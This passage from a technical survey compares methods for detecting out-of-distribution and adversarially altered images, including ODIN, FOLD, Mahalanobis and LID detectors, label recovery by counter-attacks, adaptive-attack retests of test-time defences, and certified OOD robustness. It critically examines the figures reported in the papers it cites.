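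They report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on skin images, which would be remarkable if correct. However, for the version without any movement, they list an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04%, which can't both be right because an FPR95 of 42.04% limits AUROC to 97.9%.

### Local flatness

FOLD, the detector introduced in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses second derivatives, which measure how sharply a function curves. In the paper's experiments on a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of the network's weights was 203 for in-distribution images, 1,228 for near-OOD images and 3,417 for far-OOD images.

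Computing this for every input would take far too long, so FOLD uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the final features. If $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $\bar{w}$ is the average of these vectors weighted by the class probabilities, the total curvature is

$$\sum_k p_k \lVert w_k - \bar{w} \rVert^2$$

A high value indicates an OOD image. The sum is zero when one class has all the probability. When two classes share it equally, the sum is a quarter of the squared distance between their weight vectors, so an even split between cat and dog gives a lower value than one between cat and aeroplane if the weights for cat and dog are more similar. Computing the sum requires no backward pass and takes about as long as plain classification.

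Long feature vectors also cause saturation, because they push the probabilities towards 100%, where the curve is flat. FOLD therefore divides each feature vector by its length raised to the power α, where α is near 1 for CIFAR and about 0.2 for ImageNet. Its AUROC averaged 87.2% over OpenOOD's four training sets, compared with 86.2% for nearest neighbours and 84.1% for ODIN.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from this rescaling. With α = 0, FOLD's AUROC was 89.7%, slightly below the softmax score's 89.8%. With α = 1, FOLD reached 92.5% and the softmax score computed from the same rescaled features reached 92.0%, so the curvature itself added about half a point. The gap was similar on ImageNet-200 with partial rescaling, where FOLD reached 88.7% and the softmax score 88.3%.

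FOLD can also choose α without OOD images, by hiding the true class's logit for some in-distribution images and using the results as stand-ins. This worked on CIFAR-10 but lowered AUROC by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet-1K, compared with the fixed setting.

### Choosing a direction

PRO is worth trying on a classifier with few classes, especially a robustly trained one, when the main concern is near-OOD images. It works better with GEN or a temperature-scaled score than with the plain softmax score. If the training images are available, nearest neighbours is a strong competitor and needs no repeated backward passes.

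ODIN's direction makes more sense when the expected OOD images are plainly different from the training images, as handwritten digits are from photographs, and when a sample of them confirms the benefit. A user with such a sample can choose the direction by including negative values of ε in the search. Negative values lower the confidence instead of raising it, and both signs use the same backward pass. The sample should contain several kinds of OOD image, since a sign chosen on handwritten digits could be wrong for house numbers.

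For a classifier with hundreds of classes, there is little reason to perturb the image to raise or lower its confidence. In most of these tests, ODIN did no better than rescaled features with the softmax score or FOLD, or than GradNorm's product on a network trained without heavy augmentation. These alternatives take about as long as ordinary classification.

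## Detecting adversarial examples made by standard attacks

OOD detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar images, but an adversarial example is a familiar image with a small change. Whether the same methods detect it depends largely on how far the attack moves the image past the decision boundary. The standard attacks in this section are designed to fool the classifier, not to evade a detector.

### Near the boundary or deep inside the wrong class

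Suppose a classifier takes a single number, $x$, and predicts "cat" when $x$ is positive and "dog" when $x$ is negative. The predicted label's logit exceeds the other by $10\tanh|x|$, which rises steeply from 0 at the boundary and levels off at 10.

A clean cat image is at $x = 1$. One attack moves it to −0.05, stopping as soon as the label changes, and another moves it to −2. The table shows the lead before any step, after a 0.1 step that raises confidence in the predicted label, as ODIN's does, and after a 0.1 step that lowers that confidence.

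| Image | Position | Lead | After raising step | After lowering step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 7.62 | 8.00 | 7.16 |
| Attacked, near the boundary | −0.05 | 0.50 | 1.49 | Label changes to "cat" |
| Attacked, deep inside "dog" | −2 | 9.64 | 9.70 | 9.56 |

The attacked image near the boundary has a low score, so a threshold on the plain score detects it. ODIN's step makes detection slightly harder because it raises this image's score by 0.99 and the clean image's by only 0.39. A step that lowers the confidence is more useful because it changes the attacked image's label but not the clean image's.

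The image deep inside "dog" scores higher than the clean image, so no threshold can reject it while accepting the clean one. ODIN's step narrows the gap between their scores from 2.02 to 1.70, because the curve is flatter further out. But no step size closes the gap, because both images move outwards by the same amount and the attacked one started further out. If the lead grew linearly, the step would raise all three scores equally and wouldn't help.

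There is therefore no general reason to expect ODIN's step to expose adversarial examples. A distance-based detector might still detect confident ones, a possibility the example leaves out. In a network with hundreds of features, an attack can produce a large logit for "dog" while leaving the features far from those of any real dog.

Standard attacks differ in how confident they leave the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the gap between the top two logits on 500 clean images and on attacked ones. The classifier had low confidence on images attacked with DDN, which is designed to make very small changes, and high confidence on images attacked with PGD, which made larger changes.

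The PACA detector trains one network on the pixels and another on the size of the loss gradient at each pixel, where the loss is computed with the predicted label. ODIN's step at $T = 1$ uses the signs of the same gradient. On ImageNet, the gradient network alone was 91.1% accurate on the DDN attack but only 68.5% on the Carlini-Wagner attack. The pixel network alone was 76.2% accurate on DDN and 92.2% on Carlini-Wagner.

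The gradient therefore contains information about some attacks, but ODIN's step would not necessarily detect them. At $T = 1$, saturation leaves confident clean images with very small gradients, so the step would raise confidence more for attacked images near the boundary than for these clean images.

### Feature distances and local intrinsic dimensionality

Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on four attacks in 2018. Its main rival was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues had proposed for this purpose the same year. LID estimates how many dimensions the data around an image fill. Let $r_i$ be the distance, in the network's features, from the image to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a batch of ordinary images. With $k$ neighbours,

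$$\text{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7 if a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 22 if they lie at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial examples have higher LID than clean images.

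Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images to train the detectors and choose their settings, and the rest for evaluation. They first trained each detector on the same attack it would face, then repeated the tests with training on FGSM alone. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
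|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 96.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 88.5 | 91.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.2 | 95.8 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

The results table shows that the 95.8% is an AUROC, although the paper's introduction presents it as a TNR95, which would be a much stronger result.

FGSM was the easiest attack to detect and the least effective. The classifier still labelled 24% of the FGSM images correctly, compared with under 1% for each of the other attacks.

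Training the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM alone worked well for detecting BIM, which repeats the FGSM step. Across six networks, it lowered the detector's AUROC by at most 1.8 points on BIM and 5.4 on Carlini-Wagner. The loss on DeepFool ranged from zero to 23.5 points and was largest for a ResNet trained on house numbers. LID's AUROC could fall much further, dropping from 96.9% to 55.8% on BIM for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

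A detector trained on one attack can also learn a rule that gives reversed results on another. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combines the softmax score with an estimate of how common the image's features are. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC for BIM was 96.8% when it was trained on BIM but 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM. The FGSM-trained detector therefore ranked the BIM image as more normal than the clean one in nearly all pairs, probably because the classifier had low confidence on FGSM images and high confidence on BIM images.

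Chen and Wu (2022) found a similar reversal in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which studies recordings of electrical activity in the brain instead of images. One of their detectors measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. After training on FGSM examples, its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples was between 22.5% and 30.8% for the three networks on one of the two data sets.

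On that data set, FGSM changed the recordings roughly ten times as much as Carlini-Wagner did. It probably pushed them deep into the wrong class, where predictions are stable, so the detector learned to treat stability as a sign of attack. Carlini-Wagner examples near the boundary would then look clean. The Mahalanobis detector lost at most 1.6 points when it was trained on FGSM instead of Carlini-Wagner examples.

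The Mahalanobis detector did much worse when Chen and Wu made the adversarial examples on a substitute network. In 17 of 18 tests, its AUROC was between 48% and 56%, about the same as guessing. These tests were harder in one respect, because they counted every altered recording as adversarial, even if the target network still classified it correctly.

The 2018 paper doesn't show how much input preprocessing contributes to these results. Its results on attacks combine preprocessing with features from several layers, and its test of each addition separately used house numbers as OOD images. Neither the paper nor its supplement tests preprocessing alone on the four attacks. The search for ε included 0, so it may have turned preprocessing off for some of them.

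In the supplement, Lee and colleagues call preprocessing very useful for detecting "garbage" images, which look like noise but were optimised by the team to have features close to a class average. That result doesn't show whether preprocessing helps detect slightly altered photographs.

### Attacking the input again

An attack that stops near the boundary leaves an image whose label is easy to change again. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe three detectors that use this weakness:

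- Attack as Defense, from Zhao and colleagues in 2021, attacks every input and counts the steps until its label changes. It rejects inputs whose counts look unusual compared with those of clean images.
- AttackDist measures the size of the change that the second attack needs.
- Counter-attack detection runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the input and counts the iterations. It is meant for images that someone has already attacked with the same method.

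All three lower confidence in the current label, whereas ODIN's step raises it. In the one-number example, with steps of 0.1, the label of the attacked image near the boundary changes after one step. The clean image takes about ten steps, and the attacked image deep inside "dog" takes about twenty. A detector that looks for low counts would catch the first attacked image but miss the second, because its count is even higher than the clean image's.

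Morimoto and colleagues tested Attack as Defense with several choices of second attack. JSMA changes a few influential pixels at a time, and the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted labels, without gradients. The table gives the share of adversarial examples detected and the share of clean images accepted, in per cent, on CIFAR-10:

| Second attack | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | Clean images accepted |
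|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 81.2 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 86.6 |
| JSMA | 84.3 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 100 | 85.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 52.4 | 96.1 | 65.1 | 96.7 | 96.4 |

FGSM is the hardest attack to detect here, although it is the easiest for the Mahalanobis detector. Its single large step can move an image well past the decision boundary, whereas Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The two kinds of detector might therefore work well together, although these results come from different networks.

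With BIM as the second attack, the detector has high detection rates but rejects 13.4% of clean images, so its results aren't directly comparable with a TNR95. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the inputs it rejected would be adversarial. With Boundary Attack as the second attack, the detector accepts 96.4% of clean images, close to the usual 95%, but it catches barely half of the FGSM examples.

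### Recovering the original label

Rejecting an input isn't always enough. If someone has altered a stop sign, a self-driving car still needs to know that it should stop. Morimoto and colleagues therefore use the second attack to recover the label the image had before the first attack.

Their method starts with an image that a detector has already flagged. It computes the gradient of the loss for the image's current, presumably wrong, label. It then moves the image in the direction that lowers confidence in that label until the label changes, and returns the new label. The simplest version computes the gradient once and tries longer and longer steps along its sign. It needs neither the original image nor any training.

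The argument for this is geometric. Suppose the attacker added the smallest change, $\delta$, that makes the classifier mislabel the image $x$. The image $x + \delta$ then lies just past the boundary, and undoing a tiny fraction μ of the change restores the original label:

$$C\big(x + (1-\mu)\delta\big) = C(x)$$

where $C$ gives the classifier's label. The defender doesn't know $\delta$. But if only two classes have high logits at that point and the network is roughly linear there, lowering the current label's logit leads back across the same boundary.

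Morimoto and colleagues tested seven attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. For untargeted attacks, the method recovered at least 91% of the original labels in every combination of data set, attack and second attack.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.157, and a second attack with FGSM recovered every label with an average change of only 0.0028.

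The method can recover the correct label without reversing the original change. LocalSearch, an attack that uses no gradients, makes large changes to a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the second attack moved almost at right angles to those changes but still recovered 91% of the labels, because crossing the wrong class's nearest boundary usually led back to the correct class.

Targeted attacks can break this pattern. Morimoto and colleagues aimed attacks at the classes that the model ranked second to fifth for the original image. The table gives the share of labels recovered on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with DeepFool as the second attack:

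| First attack | Second class | Third class | Fourth class | Fifth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| BIM | 99.4 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 84.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 84.5 |
| JSMA | 99.5 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 75.8 |

The FGSM images had moved much further. Their average change rose from 1.06 for the second-ranked class to 9.18 for the fifth. Other classes can then lie between the image and its original class, and the method stops at the first one it reaches. If "fox" occupied the range from −1.5 to −0.5 in the one-number example, the image at −2 would be classified as a fox before it could be classified as a cat.

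The weakness may be larger than these tests show, because they stop at the fifth-ranked of ImageNet's thousand classes and use the attacks' default settings. An attacker can push images well past the decision boundary by setting the Carlini-Wagner margin κ high, but Morimoto and colleagues didn't vary it.

The detector's errors also carry over to the final labels. When combined with Attack as Defense on CIFAR-10, using BIM for detection, the method gave the right label to only 63% to 64% of FGSM images. The detector missed 19% of the FGSM images, and label recovery failed on about a fifth of the rest. Because the method always changes the label of a flagged image, it mislabels any correctly classified clean image that the detector flags.

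### Random noise and feature squeezing

Random noise can also recover labels without using a gradient. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a defence for text classifiers to images. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. On ImageNet, with noise of Euclidean length 1, it recovered 98.8% of labels after BIM, 88.6% after Carlini-Wagner and 76.1% after FGSM, but only 26.6% after LocalSearch. Their own method, with FGSM as the second attack, recovered 98.1% after LocalSearch.

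Label recovery depends heavily on the amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 1 recovered 81.8% of labels after the Carlini-Wagner attack, but noise of length 10 recovered 14.9%. The noise has to be large enough to move the copies out of the wrong class, but small enough that they don't spread across many different classes.

Voting works surprisingly well. If the boundary near an adversarial example were flat, noise would move at most about half of the copies across it, so the vote would rarely restore the original label. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that these images often lie in a small pocket of the wrong class, mostly surrounded by the original class. If so, a detector could easily find them by checking whether random changes alter the label.

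Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector then compares the class probabilities before and after, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, found that feature squeezing took 0.005 seconds per image, compared with 0.141 for the Mahalanobis detector.

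Feature squeezing's accuracy is hard to predict, even when the attack is known. In Chen and colleagues' 2021 tests on ImageNet, it was 95.6% accurate on PGD but 55.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner, not much better than guessing. In Kaul and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it was less accurate on PGD (74.4%) than on Carlini-Wagner (86.0%). The images, networks and attack settings all differed, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal.

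Some recent detectors combine several such checks. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) creates random variations of each image by flipping, blurring, compressing or otherwise changing it. One of its measurements is the share of variations that the network labels differently from the original. It combines this with the stability of the network's features and a separate network that recognises types of attack.

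The full system reached an AUROC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, but that figure doesn't show how well label changes would work alone. The separate network also trained on the same five types of attack used in the evaluation, so the result may not carry over to new types.

### Results on newer attacks and models

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* compares the network's features for an image with the image after rounding each pixel value to a prime number. With two decimal places, for instance, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit decides whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

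The detector finds the image's neighbours in both representations, the features and the rounded pixels. It compares the distances among each set of neighbours and their labels, then gives six such measurements to a standard binary classifier. Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to change the features more than the rounded pixels, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer match.

They tested it on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on CIFAR-10. Besides PGD, the attacks included Square, which uses random search without gradients, and AdvAD, a 2024 method that makes very small changes. The table gives the percentage of clean and attacked images classified correctly. "Multiple perturbations" is a detector from 2023.

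| Attack | Network | Kaul and colleagues | Multiple perturbations | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 74.4 |
| PGD | ViT | 95.7 | 93.2 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Square | ResNet-18 | 97.6 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Square | ViT | 96.2 | 90.5 | 51.0 | 87.3 |
| AdvAD | ResNet-18 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 54.4 | 41.3 |
| AdvAD | ViT | 93.7 | 92.7 | 52.6 | 52.7 |

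The new detector also did well on attacks it hadn't trained on. After training on FGSM and PGD, it was 97.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner, compared with 90% for feature squeezing and 71% for the Mahalanobis detector. On Square, it was 93.5% accurate, slightly below feature squeezing's 94.5%.

The results for the older detectors need caution. On the ViT, the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every image as adversarial, including the clean ones, so its accuracy of about 50% reflects a badly placed threshold and is weak evidence of how well its scores rank the images. On the ResNet-18, the paper lists an AUROC of 55% and an accuracy of 89.1% for the same detector on the Square attack. These two figures can't both be right, because the precision and recall listed for that test imply an AUROC of at least 78%.

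It is also unclear why the new detector works. Kaul and colleagues varied the number of decimal places from three to eight, and accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7%. With eight places, neighbouring primes are at most 220 apart, so rounding changes a pixel value by no more than about 0.000002, less than a thousandth of one brightness level. The detector works equally well when rounding barely changes the image, so rounding can hardly be essential. Yet in another test, replacing the primes with evenly spaced values cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, and the paper doesn't convincingly explain why.

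The detector may react to any change in the image, not only to attacks. Kaul and colleagues report 96.4% accuracy on images with ordinary random noise and conclude that the detector doesn't mistake such noise for an attack. They don't make clear which images counted as adversarial in this test. If the noisy images did, the result would instead mean that the detector rejects almost all of them.

They also tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input. These were LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and a Qwen model (2024), so the results don't cover the newest systems. The detector used features from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. On three photograph collections attacked with FGSM, PGD and an automatic version of PGD, its accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 90.8% and its AUROC from 91% to 99%.

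The AUROC was 99% in most of these tests, but accuracy was usually between 87% and 90%. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99% allows an accuracy of about 95%. The detector probably ranked the images well but used a threshold that didn't suit these models. Resetting the threshold on clean images from the new system might recover some of the lost accuracy.

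## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector rejects low scores has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary. In the earlier one-number example, continuing to −2 gives the attacked image a higher score than the clean image.

Security depends on the worst change an attacker could make within the budget ρ, not on results for a fixed list of attacks. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly however the attacker changes them within ρ. Researchers can't check every possible change, so they run the strongest attacks they have. A successful attack proves a weakness, but these attacks can miss other changes that would fool the classifier. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

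### The anti-adversary layer

The anti-adversary layer, from Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, applies a close relative of ODIN's step to raise confidence in the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, \hat{y})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, without ODIN's high temperature. The usual setting is two steps with ε = 0.15, about a hundred times ODIN's usual step. Unlike ODIN, the layer never rejects an input. The network classifies the changed image and outputs that label.

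The reasoning is that an attack lowers confidence in the true label, so raising confidence should cancel the effect. Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to five adversarially trained networks and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 19 to 21 points. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

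The layer's weakness is that it raises confidence in whatever label the network predicts, including the wrong label for an image that already fools the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that making a classifier more confident in its own predictions doesn't move its decision boundary.

The one-number example shows both the failure and why the tests missed it. Suppose a layer moves every image one unit away from the boundary, which itself stays in place. The clean cat image goes from 1 to 2 and is still classified as a cat. The attacked image goes from −0.05 to −1.05 and is still classified as a "dog", so the layer has corrected nothing. But it has flattened the loss around the clean image. At $T = 1$, the slope of the loss there falls from 0.0021 to 0.000046, so an attack that follows the gradient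 has a gradient 45 times smaller to use.

An attack that uses only predicted labels is unaffected by the flattening. Croce and colleagues ran one on the best network, and robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. When they computed adversarial examples on the undefended network and tested both versions on them, each scored 63.7%. That figure is probably still too high, since AutoAttack had already reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 60.5%.

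Alfarra and colleagues noticed this problem and write that inputs that fool the original network also fool the defended one. They conclude that the original network's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended network's, but their observation implies that it is an upper bound. If the layer never changes a label, the two robust accuracies are equal, and the layer adds no worst-case robustness. Steps this large do change a few labels, but not necessarily for the better. On one CIFAR-100 network, the layer lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

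They also argue that such a well-informed attacker is unrealistic, because many online services hide their networks' gradients. However, the attack that gave 66.6% needs no gradients, only the predicted label, which any classification service returns.

The layer also made classification eight times slower in the retest.

### Hedge Defense and similar methods

Hedge Defense, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, can change the label. It takes 20 steps to maximise the sum of the losses for all $N$ classes. The idea is that misclassified images have steeper gradients, so the steps should disturb wrong predictions more than right ones. The gradient of that sum is

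$$\nabla_x \sum_k (-\log p_k) = N\Big(\sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_x z_i\Big)$$

When one class has nearly all the probability, this is $N$ times the gradient of the logit margin, so the steps go in almost the same direction as ODIN's at high temperature. When two classes share the probability, the steps raise both logits, and either may end up larger.

Wu and colleagues mostly tested Hedge Defense with adversarial examples computed on the undefended network, and reported a robust accuracy of 65.7%. Croce and colleagues got 65.9% from the same kind of test. When their attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 61.0%, below the undefended network's 63.0%. On two other networks, Hedge Defense made almost no difference. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version because no official code was available, so the two-point loss may partly reflect details of their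 implementation.

They retested nine defences that run an optimisation for each input, and every one had overstated its robustness. Five of them illustrate the range. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and running time relative to the undefended network:

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Undefended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
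| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| SODEF | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

AID-purifier trains a detector to recognise attacked images, then changes each input to make it look less attacked to that detector. On CIFAR-10, this made the classifier easier to fool.

SODEF, which adds a layer meant to keep features stable, scored well partly because of a default in the attack software AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. If a researcher attacks a robust network and then tests a defended one on the resulting images, most of those images are therefore clean. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test and 52.2% when the clean images were replaced with their altered versions.

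Adaptive Denoising Purification, which cleans images with a generative model, improved on its undefended network. But that network had no robust training, and the robustly trained network in the Hedge Defense row reaches 63.0% with no extra computation per image.

### What changes when the system can reject

These retests concern systems that must always give a label. A detector can reject an input, so the argument about the decision boundary doesn't show whether a detector works. ODIN's preprocessing step leaves every label unchanged by design, but it changes the order of the scores, and so changes which images the detector accepts.

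Rejection also makes the attacker's task harder, because the altered image needs both a wrong label and a score above τ, but the detector then rejects some clean images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many images within the perturbation budget are wrongly labelled and still score above τ, which can't be measured using attacks that ignore τ.

The retests show that a step that raises confidence can make attacks fail without making the system safer. ODIN's step could have the same effect. It uses the sign of a gradient, which jumps between −1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so an attack that differentiates the whole detector gets incomplete information. At $T = 1000$, the score's gradient is also tiny, which can cause rounding errors. An evaluation has to rule out both causes before counting a failed attack as evidence of security.

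### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at budget ρ could build a classifier that is robust at ρ/2 and never rejects anything. This result gives a way to check a detection claim without running any attack.

A detector is robust on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every altered version within distance ρ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered image. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

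The classifier handles a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ρ/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most ρ/2 to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within ρ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within ρ/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

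$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2} = \rho$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is also correct. The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector is robust.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a clean cat image is at 0 and ρ is 1. The detector labels images "cat" up to a distance of 0.2, rejects them from there to 1, and may label them "dog" beyond 1. If an attacker moves the image to 0.5, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 1, where the detector labels every image it accepts "cat", so the classifier outputs "cat". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

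Conversely, a classifier robust at ρ/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ρ by rejecting any input within ρ/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector may therefore reject more clean images.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within the budget takes far too long. The argument still matters because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. He acknowledges that nobody has proved unlimited computation wouldn't help, so a detector claim that implies an implausibly robust classifier is very doubtful but not disproved.

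To apply the test, he estimated the robust accuracy that each of 14 published detectors implied:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{clean images rejected}) - (\text{attacked images accepted}) - (\text{classifier's error})$$

For one CIFAR-10 detector, the three terms were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. The best classifier he knew of at half the budget reached 10%. In all, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best of 2021. They include three that appeared earlier with good results on standard attacks:

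| Detector | Data | Implied robust accuracy at ρ/2 | Best classifier at ρ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |

Most of the detection papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A paper that claims only to detect four named attacks does not conflict with the table. But anyone who reads the Mahalanobis results as evidence of security has to accept that the detector also implies an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. It is much more likely that the detector misses some attacks, and later work broke many of the detectors in the table.

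Results with mathematical guarantees fit the reduction closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255. With current techniques, letting a model reject inputs seems to roughly double the perturbation size at which it can guarantee a similar robust accuracy.

### Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar

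An attacker can also start with an OOD image and alter it until the detector accepts it. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) measured AUROC when the attacker can change each pixel value in every OOD image by up to 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels. The table shows their results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the OOD images. The last column gives a guaranteed lower bound on AUROC under any attack within that limit.

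| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

The standard network with the softmax score gets 0.3%, which is far worse than guessing, because nearly every altered house number scores higher than nearly every real CIFAR-10 photograph. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to have low confidence on a large collection of OOD images, improves the result on unaltered images but not on altered ones.

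Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and ATOM, which both train on altered OOD images, are much less robust than earlier work had claimed. These detectors are hard to test partly because their training makes confidence flat around OOD images, sometimes with a gradient of exactly zero, so attacks that rely on the gradient can fail. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks, including one that needs no gradient.

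These tests don't include ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector, but many detectors that score features are likely to have trouble. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020), Liang, Ma and colleagues (a different group from ODIN's) altered medical images and noise until two ImageNet networks gave them almost the same features as ordinary photographs. This cut the softmax score's AUROC to between 50% and 65%. If two images have identical features, any score computed from those features alone is also identical, including the energy score, nearest neighbours, ViM and the last-layer Mahalanobis distance.

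The argument doesn't directly cover detectors with input preprocessing. Two images with the same final features can have different gradients, so ODIN's preprocessing step may separate them again. A detector that combines several layers also uses more than the final features. But an attacker who knows about the preprocessing step or the extra layers can take them into account, so neither amounts to a defence.

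### Guarantees for altered OOD images

GOOD and ProoD calculate limits on the network's output instead of searching for attacks. They use interval bound propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for each layer gives a limit on the output that holds for every image within the budget.

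Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced GOOD, which trains a classifier to keep the upper limit on its confidence low around OOD images. They describe the loss of accuracy as small. According to the later ProoD paper, however, the limits become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow one, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 91% at best, compared with 95% for a standard network.

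ProoD avoids this by using two networks. An ordinary deep classifier gives the class probabilities, and a small separate network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the image is in-distribution. With $N$ classes, the final probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, q(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{N}$$

Only $q$ needs a guaranteed upper bound. If $q$ can't exceed 0.2 anywhere within the attacker's budget and there are ten classes, the final confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the attacker makes the deep classifier completely certain.

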